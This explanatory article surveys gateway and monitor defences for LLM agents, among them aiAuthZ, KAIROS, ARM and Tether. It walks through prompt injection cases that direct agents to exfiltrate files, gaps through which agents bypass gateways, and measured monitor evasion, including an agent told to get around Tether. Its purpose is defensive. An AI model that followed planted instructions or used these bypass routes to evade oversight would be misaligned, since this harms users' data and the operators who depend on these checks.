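# What gateway defences for LLM agents can and cannot protect against: corrupted models, compromised hosts and supply-chain attacks

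## What is a gateway-level defence, and what does it rest on?

An agent built on a large language model (LLM) can read files, run commands, send messages and change records, often for hundreds of steps without anyone watching. A gateway-level defence is a separate program between the model and the things it can affect. It inspects the agent's requests and allows, refuses or holds them. Its designers assume the model is unreliable and leave it unchanged.

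The main reason for wanting such a checkpoint is prompt injection, which is text placed where a model will read it and written to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email her the summary, but the document contains an instruction to ignore earlier ones and send internal data to an outside address. The model may comply, because it receives the user's request and the vendor's text in a single stream and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from text it is only meant to summarise. The attacker needs no password or software bug. A gateway does not make the model less susceptible to injection. At best, it blocks the actions the model then attempts, and only if a fair number of components underneath and around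 it work as intended.

### An agent at work

An agent has three parts. The model takes in text and returns text. The agent runtime is an ordinary program that calls the model in a loop and executes the tool calls it returns. The tools are the functions that the runtime offers to the model, such as reading a file or running a shell command. A tool call is only structured text with a tool's name and some arguments until the runtime executes it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a design for a gateway on a separate machine, therefore places the security decision after the model has produced the call and before the call takes effect.

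For example, a developer whose build is failing might run a coding agent in a virtual machine on her computer. A provider hosts the model, and the agent reaches it through a model gateway. A tool gateway runs on a separate server and holds the credentials for the company's systems. It sits in front of two tool servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent. One handles tickets and the other handles email. The agent's task is to fix the build, which means reading the repository, installing a package and updating the ticket that reported the failure. Nobody has asked the agent to send an email, but the email tool is available to it.

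The developer's computer is the agent host, and the separate server is the gateway host. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files and devices on behalf of every other program. A hypervisor is software that divides one physical computer into virtual machines, each with its own kernel. If an agent takes over the kernel inside its virtual machine, the hypervisor still separates the agent from the rest of the computer.

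The runtime reaches the two tool servers over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. In the July 2026 version, described in MCP's *Architecture* (2026), every request is self-contained, so a server does not need to store information from the previous one. MCP's documents use "host" differently, to mean the process that manages connections and handles the user's consent. The MCP tools specification (2026) lets the model discover and invoke tools on its own initiative but recommends a human in the loop. A tool server also supplies descriptions of how its tools behave. A blog post by the MCP project (2026) explains that the specification defines all these descriptions as hints and requires clients to treat them as untrusted by default. A server's claim that its tool is harmless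 is therefore no reason to allow a call.

The ticket update travels as follows:

1. The developer types her request. The runtime adds descriptions of the available tools and sends everything to the model gateway.
2. The model gateway chooses one of its accounts with the provider, attaches that account's key and forwards the request.
3. After some rounds of reading files and installing the package, the model returns a call to the ticket tool, with a ticket number and a new status as arguments. The call comes back through the model gateway to the runtime.
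4. The runtime passes the call to the tool gateway, which compares it with a policy: may an agent working for this developer update this ticket?
5. If so, the tool gateway attaches the ticket system's credential and forwards the call to the ticket server. The credential never enters the virtual machine.
6. The ticket changes. The server's reply goes back to the runtime and into the model's context, where it can influence the next call.

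The forwarding in step 5 is optional. By default, Kodathala's gateway only returns a verdict and leaves execution to the runtime. The example assumes forwarding because a runtime that holds the ticket credential itself can ignore the verdict.

The runtime may not do the checking in step 4 by default. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited three common toolkits for building agents (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit) and found that all three limit which tools the model gets, but none by default checks the arguments of each call before executing it. If the developer's agent has the ticket tool, such a toolkit does not by default restrict which ticket the model closes.

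### Three places for a checkpoint

A model gateway sits between the runtime and the provider. As Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, the gateway ends the client's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the provider, so it handles the whole exchange in plain text: the prompts, the tool definitions, the model's tool calls, the results that the runtime sends back and any credentials among them. For the developer, this includes any source code the agent has read. No other position gives such a full view of what the model received and proposed. But an install command passes through the gateway as one line of text, and the files that the installer then writes never pass through it. The agent also cannot tell whether the gateway returned the provider's real response or a substitute. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports a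 mild form of this problem. Its experiments reached the models through an institutional gateway, and it cautions that the model name in a response does not establish which version of the model produced it.

A tool gateway sits between the runtime and the tool servers. It receives the tool's name, its arguments and, in Kodathala's design, a verified identity for the user behind the call. This is enough to apply a rule such as "this developer's agent may update tickets in her own project". The gateway does not receive calls that the runtime handles itself. The agent reads the repository and installs the package with file and shell tools inside the virtual machine, so the gateway cannot check two of the task's three steps.

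A boundary monitor sits at the edge of the agent's sandbox or virtual machine. In the example, it would run on the developer's computer, just outside the virtual machine, and would register the package download, the edits to the shared working directory and the connection to the tool gateway. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) implements a monitor of this kind. Its advantage is that tool calls, shell commands and scripts the agent has just written all reach it as the same kinds of event, namely file operations and network requests. It cannot observe how the agent turns what it reads into what it sends. If the agent reads a secret key and encodes it before putting it in a web request, the monitor records a file read and a web request but cannot reliably connect them. In the *KAIROS* implementation, it also cannot observe files that stay on the virtual machine's own disk.

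So the boundary monitor covers the most actions but gets the least information about each. For example, an instruction to close a ticket is readable at the tool gateway, but at the edge of the virtual machine it is an encrypted request to some server until the monitor decrypts it.

### What a reference monitor requires

The standard for judging such checkpoints is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on computers that many people shared and on which some users might be hostile. The report proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every access by a program with a list of what that program's user may do. (Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, traced the idea to work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning.) The report set three requirements:

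- The mechanism must be tamper-proof. If an attacker can alter it, its verdicts mean nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves. The modern name for this property is complete mediation: no effect reaches a protected resource without passing the monitor.
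- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold.

Anderson showed how these requirements work together on a commercial system of the time, Honeywell's GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, which made it a reference monitor of sorts. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, which breaks the second requirement. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, it breaks the third, because it was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long. The system also failed the first requirement, since testers had already broken in several times.

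The concept is limited by assumptions that Anderson stated plainly: the system identifies its users correctly, someone physically guards the machines, communications are protected and the hardware works properly. Anderson thought hardware faults were a small worry, with only a few isolated incidents reported.

Designers of agent gateways now claim that their systems meet the 1972 requirements. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), a tool gateway built as an MCP proxy. ARM checks each call in four layers: fixed limits, the origin of the data in the call, constraints that follow from the tool's declared inputs, and the operator's own rules. A refusal at any layer blocks the call. ARM also keeps track of its refusals, because an agent can learn from them. If a refusal reveals that a protected file exists, for example, the agent can pass that fact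 on in a harmless-looking email. ARM blocked the final step in three constructed attack scenarios, while a version with simpler tracking of data origins allowed all three. Because the scenarios were built to isolate three features, they demonstrate the mechanism but provide little evidence about attacks in general.

Chinaei claims all three reference-monitor properties for ARM, and each claim needs a qualification.

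Complete mediation holds "under the deployment model", in which the agent interacts with the outside world only through tool calls and ARM is the only path to the tools. Whether these conditions hold depends on how the machines are set up, and the proxy's code cannot ensure them. If ARM runs in the developer's tool gateway, the ticket update goes through it but the package installation does not.

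ARM is tamper-proof in that it runs in a separate process from the model, and the threat model assumes that the attacker cannot modify it. A separate process is good protection against something that can only emit text, but probably much weaker against an agent with a shell on the same machine.

The enforcement code is about 910 lines of Python, short enough for a reviewer to read. ARM's verdicts also depend on the Python interpreter, a graph library and the kernel, which are all much longer.

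### The trusted computing base

Those extra pieces belong to ARM's trusted computing base (TCB), the set of components that must behave correctly for a security guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means that the guarantee depends on the component, whether or not anyone has grounds for confidence in it.

Designers define the trusted computing base (TCB) differently. For Hempel and colleagues, it consists of the isolation layer, the monitor and the host. Palumbo and colleagues count the code that intercepts actions, the code that tracks where data came from and the monitor itself, and they also assume that the policy reflects what the user wants. *AGATE* (2026), another runtime defence, includes the parts of the host that the monitor depends on, such as the access controls that protect its policy and the channel that delivers a human's approval. *AGATE* also warns that declaring the rest of the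 runtime outside the TCB does not remove these dependencies, and this applies to the shorter lists too.

Formal proof does not remove these assumptions either. *Agenra* (2026) presents a policy language for tool calls with a verified core, but its guarantee still requires that tools perform only their declared effects. If the ticket server updates the ticket but also copies its text to a stranger, the data leaks even though the monitor approved only a permitted call.

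Putting the tool gateway on its own server changes what the defence has to trust. Kodathala can treat the agent's process and all its output as hostile, because the policy and credentials are kept elsewhere. The design must instead trust the gateway host and its master encryption key, and Kodathala concedes that a fully compromised host defeats it. Xie and colleagues go further for the model gateway by using remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which program is running. However, they assume an honest model and an honest provider, which Kodathala does not need to do. They guarantee only that the bytes between agent and provider arrive unread and unaltered, which does not stop a malicious tool call from being delivered.

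### Confinement and authorization

A gateway is meant to provide both confinement and authorization, which people often confuse but Hempel and colleagues distinguish. Confinement guarantees that effects leave the agent's environment only through the monitor, and only once the monitor releases them. Authorization is the decision about which effects to release.

Suppose an attacker has planted a line in the repository's documentation that instructs any agent reading it to email the build's configuration file to an outside address. The developer's agent calls the email tool. Confinement forces the email through a checkpoint, but if the policy there permits email to any address, the message goes out even though every component has worked as designed. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. Kodathala acknowledges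 the same gap. Verifying the user's identity stops a stranger who pretends to be the developer, but an injection that acts through the developer's own session is restricted only by the limits on the arguments and rate of her tool calls.

Confinement also deserves more confidence than authorization. It can hold against a fully hostile agent because it depends on the TCB, not on the agent's behaviour. Authorization depends on a policy that someone wrote in advance and, in many designs, on guesses about what the user meant. Hempel and colleagues therefore state confinement as a guarantee and treat authorization as something to measure.

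Which components a gateway must trust depends on where it runs. For example, the tool gateway can treat the developer's computer as hostile, but the boundary monitor runs on that computer and so must trust it. The table shows this example for both.

| Component | Tool gateway on its own server | Boundary monitor on the developer's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Distrusts | Distrusts |
| Provider and model gateway | Distrusts; an altered tool call still meets the policy | Must trust not to work with the attacker, if it lets model traffic pass freely |
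| Agent runtime and the virtual machine's kernel | Distrusts | Distrusts |
| Repository, package, text of tickets and emails | Distrusts | Distrusts, unless the policy declares the source trusted |
| Kernel and hypervisor of the developer's computer | Distrusts, except that the developer's signing key must stay secret if she keeps it there | Must trust |
| Kernel, software and stored credentials of the gateway server | Must trust | Not needed for confinement |
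| Ticket and email tool servers | Must trust to do only what they declare; distrusts the text they return | Cannot observe what they do after receiving a request |
| Policy | Must trust | Must trust for authorization; not needed for confinement |
| Processor and other hardware | Must trust in the gateway server | Must trust in the developer's computer |

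## What does a gateway stop when its assumptions hold?

This section assumes that every component a gateway has to trust behaves correctly, so the host is sound, the credentials stay secret and every relevant call reaches the checkpoint. Two designs from 2026 give a fair idea of what a gateway can achieve under these conditions. Kodathala's aiAuthZ, published in July as a single-author preprint, is a tool gateway that runs on a separate server. KAIROS, from Hempel and colleagues in October, is a boundary monitor.

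### Signed requests and a policy out of reach

aiAuthZ takes a user's authority from a signature and ignores any claim in the text, such as "the owner has approved this".

Each user holds a secret key. When the developer types her request, her client uses the key to compute a signature over five items: her user identifier, the session, a hash of the message (a short fingerprint that changes if the message does), the time, and a nonce, which is a random value that the client uses only once. The gateway then makes three checks:

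1. The timestamp must fall within a window, 300 seconds by default.
2. The signature must match the one that the gateway computes with its own copy of the key.
3. The nonce must be new. A repeated nonce means that someone has captured an old message and sent it again.

The first verified message ties the session to its sender, and the gateway rejects messages from anyone else in that session. Each later verified message becomes the session's active message for a limited time. The runtime must attach the active message's identifier to every tool call, so a call fails if the user has made no recent request.

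The gateway next applies its policy. It checks whether the user's role may use the tool, and in the shipped configuration it refuses any tool that the policy omits. It then checks the arguments, such as file paths, web addresses, recipients and the size of a write. Finally, it applies a rate limit. Refused calls don't count towards the limit, so an attacker cannot use them to exhaust the developer's allowance. Because the policy stays on the gateway's server, a manipulated agent cannot read or change it.

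The gateway records every decision as a row in an audit log. Each row includes the hash of the previous row, so an edit or deletion breaks the chain and a check can find the first break. Someone with full control of the database could still recompute the whole chain. The operator can detect this only by regularly copying the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can alter. The log also has limited value as evidence to outsiders, because the gateway holds a copy of every user's key and could produce a valid signature itself.

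### One allowed call and one refused call

Suppose the developer has the role of "member", and the operator lets members use the ticket tool and send email to company addresses only. (As shipped, aiAuthZ closes the email tool to everyone except owners.)

The agent fixes the build and proposes to mark the ticket as resolved. The runtime attaches the identifier of the developer's signed request. The gateway verifies that the request is recent and came from her, that members may use the ticket tool, and that she is within her rate limit. It logs the decision, attaches the ticket system's credential and forwards the call.

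But the agent has also read the planted line in the repository's documentation, and it calls the email tool to send the build's configuration file to an outside address. The runtime attaches the same identifier, because the developer's request is still active. The call passes the identity and role checks, but the recipient is not on the list, so the gateway refuses the call, logs it and returns the reason to the runtime.

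The signature played no part in that refusal. It covers what the developer wrote, and the model proposed the email later. The signature therefore proves that she made a recent request, but not that she asked for this email. If the planted line had named a colleague's address, the gateway would have sent the file.

Identity binding is meant to stop impostors. Kodathala tested it on nine cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks attacking live agents. The full design blocked all nine. A version that checked only arguments blocked four, because in the other five an impostor used a tool that the real owner needs. This weaker version was Kodathala's own reimplementation of a rival's policy logic, so the comparison shows how much the identity check adds, not how well the rival product works.

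### The measured effect of aiAuthZ

Kodathala also gave 15 models up to eight attack scenarios adapted from the same study. Each model faced each of its scenarios five times, and a dangerous call in any of the five runs counted as an attempt. Without the gateway, the models that faced all eight scenarios refused between 38% and 100% of them, and the most expensive model refused half. Another model, which faced only four scenarios, refused 25%. With the gateway, no dangerous call succeeded for any model.

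The 0% follows almost directly from the setup, as Kodathala says. The test treated the caller as a non-owner, and every attack needed an owner-only tool, so the policy was certain to refuse. The useful finding is that the outcome no longer depended on the model. A separate test placed an instruction to leak data in the middle of a log and lengthened the log from about 500 to 48,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads). One model refused at the shortest length and complied at every longer one. The gateway blocked all 12 attempts across five models because its decisions do not depend on the surrounding text.

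A harder test needs attacks that use the victim's own authority. For this, Kodathala and Hempel's group both use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and a set of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. It plants instructions for the attacker's goals in content that the agent reads during its task. Pairing tasks with goals gives 629 security cases. Ordinary code then checks the outcome, such as whether the money moved, because a language model acting as judge might fall for the same injection.

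AgentDojo reports three figures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

In 17% of cases, the tools the user's task requires are also enough for the attack. Taking tools away from the agent cannot help there, so a defence has to examine the arguments in its tool calls.

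Kodathala ran 20 pairs from the banking suite on each of two 2026 models, with a policy that permitted payments only to known payees. The gateway blocked all seven attacker-directed calls that the models made. It also refused one legitimate payment to a new payee, and benign utility fell from 100% to 80% on both models. Every block came from the list of payees, so any gateway with the same list would have performed as well.

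The attack success rate was already 0% without a defence, so the gateway showed no benefit on that measure. This is partly a limitation of the measure. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) points out that an attack success rate cannot distinguish a model that recognises an attack from a surrounding system that blocks it, and instead sorts outcomes by the layer that stopped the attack. Kodathala's count of seven blocked calls is informative because it likewise shows what the gateway stopped, although the models' 0% baseline means none of those calls would have completed the attacker's goal as the benchmark defines it.

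### Waiting before deciding

A gateway that can only allow or refuse a call has to decide when the call arrives, and evidence of whether it is harmful may not exist yet. Hempel and colleagues give the example of a setup guide with instructions for a coding agent to install a pre-commit hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a set of changes to the repository. Many projects use such hooks, so refusing them all would disrupt ordinary work, but a malicious hook might steal a key the first time it runs.

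KAIROS therefore has a third verdict. It can release an effect, refuse it, or defer it and let the agent continue. In the developer's case it would work as follows:

1. The agent writes the hook into the repository. The monitor keeps the real working directory unchanged and puts the write into a separate layer. The agent is shown both layers merged, as if the write had happened.
2. The agent carries on and commits its fix, which runs the hook.
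3. The hook tries to send the developer's private key to an outside server. That request also has to cross the boundary, and the policy refuses it.
4. With this evidence available, the monitor discards the layer that contains the hook. Had the hook been harmless, the monitor would have merged the layer into the real directory.

Network requests are harder to hold. If the reply would only report success, KAIROS can hold the request and give the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the content of the reply, the monitor must decide whether to allow the request before sending it. The monitor also cannot erase a discarded step from the model's context, so it must tell the agent that the step did not take effect.

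The policy handles most effects by itself. It refuses any effect that an explicit rule forbids. Otherwise it checks whether the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient or a command, come from a trusted source, and whether the destination may receive the data. The monitor releases the effect if both checks pass and defers otherwise.

A decision oracle then decides whether to release the deferred effects. The oracle may be a person, but in the experiments it was a separate language model without tools. It receives the user's task, the policy, the record of what the agent did and the origin of each suspicious value. It can release only what the policy deferred and cannot overturn a refusal. An unreadable answer counts as a refusal. The oracle must read the untrusted content to judge it, so an attacker can try to persuade it too.

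### The measured effect of KAIROS

Hempel and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo and on two extensions of it. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks in which the agent works out the steps as it goes. AutoDojo adds an attacker that rewrites each injection over six rounds in response to the defence. For the two extensions, the figures without the defence come from the benchmarks' own publications.

| Benchmark and agent model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, KAIROS | Benign utility, undefended | Benign utility, KAIROS |
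|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

The slightly higher benign utility on AgentDojo is probably noise, since each configuration ran only once. A strict configuration that refuses everything the policy would defer had about the same attack success rate but completed only 42.7% of benign tasks. So the policy provides nearly all the security, and the oracle makes the system usable. In the benign runs the policy released 83% of effects directly, and the oracle refused only one of the rest.

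Waiting reduces utility on longer tasks. On AgentDyn, utility under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1% because later steps often needed the real result of a step the monitor was holding. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on AutoDojo exploited tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document. The oracle treated the attacker's text in such a document as authorised by the user.

These figures measure the policy and the oracle, but not the boundary. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so there was no virtual machine to monitor. An adapter turned each simulated call into an event with a tool name and labelled arguments, which a real boundary monitor would not receive. The test was harsh in one respect, because the policies lacked the explicit refusal rules that a real deployment would have.

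The choice of agent also matters. Undefended GPT-4.1 carried out 43.1% of the attacks in the banking suite. Kodathala's two newer models each faced 20 attacks with the same style of injection and carried out none. Much of the drop from 47.0% may therefore reflect protection that a current model needs less, at least against a fixed, well-known attack. I give more weight to the AutoDojo result because its attacker adapts, although its agent is an older and smaller model.

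### Permitted calls that add up to harm

Both designs can still fail when every assumption holds, for example through a series of calls that the policy permits individually. The developer's agent might copy a few lines of the configuration file into each of ten ticket comments. Each comment reveals little, but anyone who can read the tickets can reconstruct the file. *AGATE* makes the general point that the order and arguments of legitimate operations can determine whether their combination crosses a protected boundary.

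*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a calendar agent whose user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure. In 22 of 60 runs, the agent exceeded the limit through calls that were each permitted individually. A guard that compared each call with the user's purpose only reduced this to 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total of what the agent had disclosed eliminated the violations and blocked none of the harmless control runs. With a second model, the agent never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

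A gateway can catch this kind of harm if it keeps a record of earlier calls and someone has specified what it should add up. The simplest case is an agent repeating an approved action. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) separates the decision to approve an action from the limit on how many times an agent may use that approval, and its system, CapLease, enforces the limit.

Pandey and colleagues also prove that some violations cannot be detected by any monitor that examines one run at a time, unless it also raises false alarms. Their example is a scheduling assistant that may disclose whether the user is free but must not let the reason she is busy affect its answer. In one run, the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers 10 o'clock. In another, the same slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers 11 o'clock. Either offer is acceptable on its own, and only comparing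 the two runs shows that the reason affected the answer.

The rule can be written as a condition on any two runs, t and t′:

If low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Here low is the task and other non-sensitive input, and hi is the sensitive context. D keeps only the part of hi that the purpose authorises, which in the example is the list of free slots. The agent's disclosure is obs, and α keeps the parts of obs that matter to the policy. In words, two runs with the same non-sensitive input and the same authorised information must disclose the same policy-relevant information.

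The condition holds trivially when t and t′ are the same run, so every run complies when taken alone. A monitor that receives only one run and never flags a compliant one can therefore never flag anything, however capable the model inside it is.

The experiment matched the proof. Nine language models judged such runs one action at a time, in 30 trials each. Eight never objected, and the ninth objected in three trials, compared with one trial for a harmless control. When the same models received both runs together, eight identified the violation every time and the ninth did so in 17 of 30 trials. An operator who cares about such leaks has to compare runs, audit them afterwards, tolerate false alarms or withhold the sensitive reason from the agent when it writes its answer.

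It is unclear how often real agents leak this way, because the scenarios were synthetic and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not leak in any of 80 episodes. Hempel and colleagues note that none of their benchmarks builds an attack from individually legitimate steps, so the KAIROS results offer little reassurance about harmful sequences in general.

### Wrong and missing rules

A gateway enforces the policy it has, which may not match what the user wants. *Agenra* gives an example where an agent should send a report to one person once. If an operator raises the sending limit to two, legitimate workflows still work, but a second send can now pass. The monitor cannot detect the mistake because the intention to send only once is no longer written down anywhere.

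Widening a permission can both block legitimate work and allow actions the task doesn't permit. Suppose a task may delete file A once and file B once. The policy lists one deletion of B and then one deletion of A, and the monitor counts each call against the first unused permission that fits. An operator then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B. It can also delete A a second time, which the task doesn't allow.

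The *Agenra* experiments applied 67 systematic changes to policies. Five let forbidden actions through, 22 blocked useful work, and another two did both. The rest changed no verdict or failed to parse. Errors that block useful work are easier to notice because users complain, whereas an error that permits too much may stay hidden until someone exploits it.

Some systems fill gaps in the policy while the agent runs. In *ToolFence* (2026), when the policy does not cover a legitimate next step, a judge can extend it, and the new permission applies to later calls of the same shape. KAIROS is more restrictive because each release covers only one effect, so the same untrusted value triggers another deferral the next time. Reusable permissions save time, but a mistaken grant also applies to every later call of the same shape.

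### Harm through text alone

An agent can also do harm without causing any forbidden effect. In an example from Debenedetti and colleagues, a user asks for a hotel recommendation, and one hotel's listing contains an instruction to always recommend that hotel. The agent makes only the calls that the task needs and then gives a corrupted answer. Similarly, a planted line might lead the developer's agent to report that a failing security test is obsolete and that she should delete it. If she believes the report, she deletes the test under her own authority.

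Hempel and colleagues' threat model excludes harm caused by the agent's response text, and Kodathala's gateway does not judge content. A content filter, the obvious supplement, detects different problems and can miss attacks that read like ordinary requests. For this reason, a safety classifier that Kodathala ran on the eight attack scenarios flagged only four. Such a filter would probably also miss a false but polite claim about a test.

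## Can an agent act without passing through the gateway?

The results in the previous section hold only for calls that reach the checkpoint. Whether every relevant call reaches it depends on the deployment.

Let P be the set of paths by which an agent can cause an effect, and let M be the subset of those paths that the gateway checks. For a protected resource r, let P(r) be the paths that reach it. The gateway protects r only if

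P(r) ⊆ M.

A single path outside M voids the guarantee for r. A claim such as "95% of paths mediated" is therefore weak evidence of security, because an attacker needs only one unmediated path and can choose it.

In the developer's case, the ticket tool reaches the ticket system through the tool gateway. But if a colleague once saved a test script in the repository with a working ticket-system password inside, the agent can run it from its shell, and the ticket system will accept the request even though the gateway never handled it. P(r) then has a path outside M, although nobody has changed the gateway or its policy. A vendor therefore cannot promise complete mediation for a product in general, and someone has to check the actual installation.

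### A runtime that keeps its own tools

In the most ordinary case, an agent bypasses the gateway without any attacker, by using another tool that does the same job. Kodathala connected aiAuthZ to two agent runtimes and left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools to perform the sensitive action and never called the gateway, since nothing forced it to. Kodathala reports this in one sentence and doesn't give the number of runs, so the result shows that the bypass happens but not how often.

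A separate live test used OpenClaw, a self-hosted runtime, with the gateway on another virtual machine. A user without owner rights signed a message, and the gateway refused the shell call that followed. Kodathala did not run the full destructive sequence on an unprotected machine because it could have done real damage. The test confirms that the gateway refuses a forbidden call it receives, but leaves open whether the agent could have acted without going through the gateway.

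### Guardrail libraries inside the agent's process

Some defences are libraries that the runtime loads and calls before it uses a tool. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes one that rewrites disguised shell commands into plain form, compares them with 170 rules and returns a verdict. It gave the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 test scenarios, but that figure covers only actions that the runtime submits for checking. Yang assumes that the library and the runtime can be trusted, and explicitly excludes an attacker who already controls the runtime.

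*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) explains why such a library cannot be a security boundary. All the code in a process (a running program with its own memory) has the same rights. If an attacker gets the agent to run code there, that code can skip the call to the library, replace the checking function in memory, or change the verdict before the runtime reads it. These attacks don't exploit a bug, so a better-written library would not prevent them.

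As with ARM's separate process, much depends on whether the agent has a shell. An agent with a shell under the runtime's user account can often alter the library's files on disk. If the agent has no shell, a library can still catch mistakes, and Yang designed AgentTrust mainly to guard against accidental damage by over-eager agents.

### Counting the paths in a kernel gateway

Son's own design puts the gateway in the kernel, where the agent's code cannot reach it. The kernel is part of Anima OS, an experimental operating system that runs agents as WebAssembly, a portable instruction format. Agents run in a closed-off region of memory and can affect anything outside it only through "host functions" that the kernel offers.

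Each tool call goes through six layers. The gateway checks the call's format, the agent's trust level and its call rate, and scans for known injection patterns. A language model then judges whether the call is dangerous, and the gateway applies 12 fixed rules. If the language model is unavailable, the gateway refuses every call.

Son, whose paper is a single-author preprint, also wrote a test program that lists the paths from agents to the system. It found 59:

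| Kind of path | Total | Checked by the gateway | No check needed, according to Son | Reaches resources unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host functions | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Registered tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All paths | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

System calls are an ordinary program's requests to the kernel. The ten paths in the fourth column either read only descriptive information or touch no resource that the gateway governs. But the last six paths store and fetch data, read and write saved values, and send and receive messages, all without a check. For any protected resource they reach, P(r) ⊆ M is false. Son plans to close them in a later version.

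An earlier version of the paper claimed full mediation over 123 paths. Son, who wrote the operating system and had all its source code, withdrew that claim after a fresh count found six gaps. An operator who assembles a runtime, a gateway and several tools from different suppliers has less basis for assuming that coverage is complete.

The six gaps may matter less for sandboxed agents than they appear to in the table. In Son's threat model, WebAssembly agents cannot make system calls directly, so the gaps probably concern programs that run natively on Anima OS. But the count includes only paths that Son knew to list, and leaves out faults in the compiler that keeps WebAssembly code inside its region and flaws in the kernel.

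Even if every tool call passed through the gateway, it would still misjudge some of them. On 101 calls that Son wrote and labelled, the gateway allowed 7 of the 37 dangerous ones and blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the language model's judgement, it allowed 27 of the dangerous calls. That judgement takes about 358 milliseconds with one of the models tested, which limits the gateway to roughly 2.8 calls a second. The other layers and the audit record together take about 11 microseconds.

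### Declared calls and actual effects

A tool gateway allows or blocks a call based on what is declared in the call. For the ticket update, the ticket number and new status describe the effect almost completely. For a shell command that runs a script, the declaration may include only the script's name, and not the files the script reads or the servers it contacts.

A boundary monitor such as KAIROS does receive those file and network operations, but it cannot reliably link a secret the agent reads to an encoded request it sends later. Tracing system calls helps with this, because it follows individual programs while they run. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, built a monitor on this principle:

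1. Like KAIROS, Tether keeps a command's changes in a separate layer on top of the real files.
2. It records the system calls of the command and of every process the command starts. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. It translates these records into simple actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and assumes the worst about where data went. If a program reads file A and then writes file B, Tether treats B as containing A's data.
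4. It attaches a label to each file, such as "public" or "sensitive". The labels spread with the data, and the policy checks each action against them.
5. The proxy forwards a request only if the policy allows everything up to that point. At the end, Tether either merges the layer into the real files or discards it.

In Sistla and colleagues' example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site. It then copies the company's server inventory into the report and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, because the report now carries the inventory's label. A gateway that checked only the command's text would have to treat both uploads alike.

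The researchers replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In the attack runs, the agent had a hidden harmful task as well as an ordinary one. For comparison, they tested Auto Mode, a monitor in the coding agent Claude Code that uses a language model to review proposed actions.

| Monitor | Attack runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
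| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Auto Mode did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts in either setting, because the command line does not reveal what a script will do.

The 100% figure covers only runs in which every action took place in the foreground and Tether could model it. An agent that writes malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit breaks no data-flow rule, and Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs require someone or something to judge the content. They also refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so I expect somewhat worse figures on unfamiliar work.

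Tether also had gaps in its coverage. When the researchers told an agent to get around the monitor, early versions failed to track hard links, which give one file a second name. As the researchers fixed such faults over three versions, the agent's success rate at evading the monitor fell from 40% to 0%. Some channels remain hard to follow. Shared memory moves data without the usual read and write calls, so Tether blocks it. Tracing ends when the foreground command does, so a strict policy must also forbid background processes, which would inconvenience developers who need to keep a test server running.

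False alarms also tend to affect ordinary development work. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved edits to protected system files that the task had not requested, some of them made while installing a package. Another 17 involved commands that opened secret files, such as a search through the whole disk, so Tether had to treat the contents as exposed to the agent. The tracing tool also slowed the experiments noticeably, and Tether can currently decrypt secure web traffic only for the simulated sites used in testing.

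### Closing the paths around a gateway

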